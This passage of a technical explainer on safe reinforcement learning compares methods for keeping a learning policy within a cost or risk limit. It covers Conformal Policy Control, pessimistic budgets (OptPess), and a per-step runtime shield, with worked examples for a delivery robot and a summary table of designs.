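In one experiment, an algorithm chose which records to add to its training data, and some records were off limits. On three datasets, CPC kept the rate of forbidden choices at the 20% target. In another, a small language model proposed sequences for a synthetic problem modelled on molecular design. Without CPC, more than 80% of its proposals eventually broke the problem's rules, while CPC held the rate to the chosen tolerance. Prinster and colleagues also added CPC to a standard method for constrained Bayesian optimization. With a tolerance of 40%, the violation rate stayed well below that limit. Without CPC, the violation rate was much higher at all three exploration settings, and the rewards were similar or slightly lower.

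CPC sometimes improved performance, probably because the system wasted fewer trials on forbidden options. In the sequence problem, this happened at tolerances above 60%, which would be unacceptable for collisions.

Each choice in these experiments has its own loss, whereas the robot's cost builds up over a trip of 1,000 steps. Extending CPC to whole trips would be difficult because the ratios for the individual steps multiply. If a new policy makes each of the 1,000 actions on a trip 1% more likely, the ratio for the trip is about 21,000, so a cap strict enough to be useful would leave the policy almost unchanged.

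### Safe on average, or safe this time?

CPC's guarantee applies to the average risk across the calibration datasets that engineers might have collected. If nine in ten of those datasets lead to a policy with a 5% risk and the tenth leads to one with a 55% risk, the average is 10%, which satisfies a 10% limit. But engineers who happen to collect the tenth dataset will deploy a robot with a 55% risk.

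Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), who include CPC's lead author, raise this objection in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*. They also point out that CPC's proof uses exact weights, which require a sum over every possible order of the data. Nobody can calculate that sum for more than a few cases, and the proof doesn't cover the approximation CPC uses in practice.

An alternative method takes a finite list of candidate policies and estimates the most by which any candidate's true risk might exceed its estimated risk. It adds this allowance to every candidate's estimated risk and accepts only candidates whose total stays within the tolerance. If none qualifies, the system uses a known safe policy. This is a uniform bound adapted to data that earlier policies helped to create.

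The two selection rules were compared on a task where a system removes doubtful claims from medical answers and must limit the share of false claims among those it keeps. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, CPC's rule stayed within the limit on average but exceeded it in too many individual splits. The new rule stayed within the limit as often as required but removed more true claims.

The new guarantee is asymptotic, meaning it holds only in the limit of unlimited data, so it doesn't cover a robot's first weeks. The update-dependent radius avoids this by using a stricter quantile. With 200 recorded runs and a target of 90%, ordinary conformal prediction uses the 181st smallest error. To be 95% confident that the radius calculated from those particular runs meets the target, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues must use the 198th, which makes the radius depend on the few largest errors.

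### Starting below the budget

Another approach is to start with a cost limit below the true one and relax it as the estimates improve. FlexDOME, a cancellation-free method for cost budgets, does this. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) shows that the protection depends heavily on whether the engineers already have a safe policy.

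If they have one, with a known cost $c_0$ below the budget *d*, the algorithm OptPess-LP follows it at first. It adds to each estimated cost an allowance that shrinks as the robot gathers data:

$$\hat c(s,a)+(1+H|S|)\sqrt{\frac{Z}{\max(N(s,a),1)}}.$$

Here *N*(*s*, *a*) is the number of times the robot has taken action *a* in state *s*, *H* is the number of steps per episode, |*S*| is the number of states, and *Z* is a logarithmic term. The allowance also covers errors in the estimated transition probabilities. Once the safe policy's pessimistic cost drops below the midpoint between $c_0$ and *d*, other policies close to it must be safe too. The algorithm then picks the most promising policy whose pessimistic cost is within the budget.

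With high probability, no policy it uses ever exceeds the budget, because the bounds hold for all states and actions at once. Over *K* episodes with |*A*| possible actions, the reward lost grows roughly as

$$\frac{H^3}{d-c_0}\sqrt{|S|^3|A|K}.$$

The safe policy's slack, *d* − $c_0$, is in the denominator of this bound. With a budget of 25, the bound is 20 times larger for a safe policy with a cost of 24 than for one with a cost of 5. A cautious initial policy is therefore valuable even if nobody intends to keep it, because its slack leaves room for exploration.

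If engineers know that a safe policy with a certain cost exists but don't know the policy itself, they can't start with it. They can instead use OptPess-PrimalDual, which trains against a tightened limit *d* − $m_k$, where the margin $m_k$ in episode *k* shrinks roughly as 1/√*k*. Its total violation stays below a fixed number however long it runs, but this total is a weak measure because cautious episodes offset violations.

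The fixed number can also be very large. One example is a problem with 10 states, two actions and 10 steps per episode, where the budget is 6 and the safe policy's cost is 1. At 95% confidence, the margin in the proof takes about three billion episodes to shrink to half of the safe policy's slack, and the proof allows violations until then.

Both margins disappear as data accumulate, because they cover only the error from having too little data. They don't protect against a faulty detector, since more data only narrows the margins around the wrong figure.

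Sometimes the safety limit is uncertain, for instance when a car enters an area with unfamiliar rules. In *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, Zuo and He (2025) estimate the limit from experience and can train the policy against a pessimistic estimate. They prove only that the total violation grows no faster than about the square root of the number of episodes, so the total may keep growing.

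### Recalculating the limit at every step

Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, turns the budget for a whole episode into a limit on each action. If the budget is *B*, the cost so far is $C_t$ and the episode lasts *T* steps, the limit at step *t* is

$$\tau_t=g_t\,\frac{B-C_t}{T-t}.$$

The factor $g_t$ is at most 1 and is smaller when traffic is dense or changing. A shield allows an action if its predicted cost is within the limit and otherwise substitutes a fallback. If the delivery robot has used 15 of its 25 units by step 500 of 1,000, it has 10 left for the remaining 500 steps, so the next action's predicted cost can be at most 0.02.

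This rules out the coin-tossing robot, because every trip must stay within 25, not just the average trip. Each action can use at most its share of the remaining budget, so that budget never falls below zero. Tomashevskiy's own theorem is weaker because it assumes that the limits add up to no more than the budget, but on a trip with no cost and $g_t$ equal to 1, they add up to about 187.

The rule can't stop a burst of cost at the end of a trip. If each close step costs 1, the limit starts at 0.025 and blocks every close step for the first 975 steps. If the robot has used none of its budget by then, the limit reaches 1 with 25 steps left, and the robot can use the whole budget on consecutive close steps. A policy trained behind this shield could learn to do its pushing at the end. Costs that rise gradually with proximity would make the robot's use of the budget more spread out, but unused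 budget would still loosen the later limits.

The shield also needs accurate cost predictions and a fallback action within the limit. If the robot's predictor assigns the glass corridor zero cost, the shield will let the robot through.

In four simulated driving tasks, the shield reduced the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. The car's minimum distance from other vehicles or boundaries also fell, for example from 25.4 to 19.8 in a merging task, so the shield wasn't simply keeping the car further away. The baseline was the same policy without a shield, so the results don't show whether a fixed threshold would have worked as well. The policy had also learned to drive without the shield, so the test gives little evidence of what a policy trained with the shield would learn to exploit.

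### The designs compared

The table compares these designs with the earlier ones. "What training can still gain" means the reward a policy could earn by giving up protection while obeying the written rule.

| Design | What training can still gain | Assumption behind the protection | Price | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on average cost | All the slack; bad episodes offset by cheap ones | The limit is the true one and the cost count is accurate | Only the reward that the limit rules out | Proofs; simulated robots |
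| Limit on each episode's excess cost | Cost up to the limit in every episode | The cost count is accurate | 2% and 18% of reward in two comparisons | Simulated car |
| Threshold on the probability of a bad run | Worse runs beyond the threshold | Severity beyond the threshold doesn't matter | Not measured separately | Models of investors |
| Tail or variance limit | Rare, extreme losses under a tail limit; much less under a variance limit | Estimates of the tail or variance are accurate | The variance limit earned less than the tail limit in all three tasks | Simulated robots and a grid |
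| Uniform confidence bound | Nothing, if the bound is valid | Correct limits on smoothness and noise | Up to 30% of runs never started with correct settings | Synthetic functions |
| Pessimistic cost critic | Errors that the critics share | Disagreement reveals error | Varies; can weaken the training signal | Simulated robots |
| Worst-case constraint with adversarial training | Errors outside the set, or missed by the training attack | Real errors stay inside the set | 10% to 56% of reward | Simulated robots |
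| Shared responsibility between drivers | Any allowance for drivers who do less than their share | Other drivers comply | Less than a worst-case rule | 120 simulated scenarios |
| Filter kept after training | Unsafe actions that the filter misses | The filter is correct and always present | None in theory; harder training in practice | Simulators; legged robots |
| Radius that grows with the update | Violations within the permitted rate | A valid limit on how people react to a new policy | A wide radius at first and gradual updates | Simulated car, quadcopters and maze |
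| Conformal Policy Control | Uneven risk across situations and calibration sets | A safe first policy and unchanging conditions | Limited departure from the safe policy | Data selection; sequence design |
| Budget tightened during learning | All the slack, once the margin has shrunk | Accurate costs and a safe policy with slack | Slow learning, especially with little slack | Proofs; small random problems |
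| Limit recalculated at every step | A burst of cost late in the episode | Accurate cost predictions and a safe fallback | Reward lost at each intervention | Four simulated driving tasks |

Few experiments compare different kinds of design directly. The touchdown game between legged robots compared a filter with cost budgets, and the Canary experiments compared a variance limit with a tail limit. Researchers tested the last four designs in the table on different tasks and with different measures of safety, so their results can't be ranked. A useful comparison would test each design on the same task, with the same data and the same hidden fault in its cost measurements. Researchers would then record the true cost over increasingly long training runs, because a design that looks safe after a short run may look safe only because the optimizer was weak.
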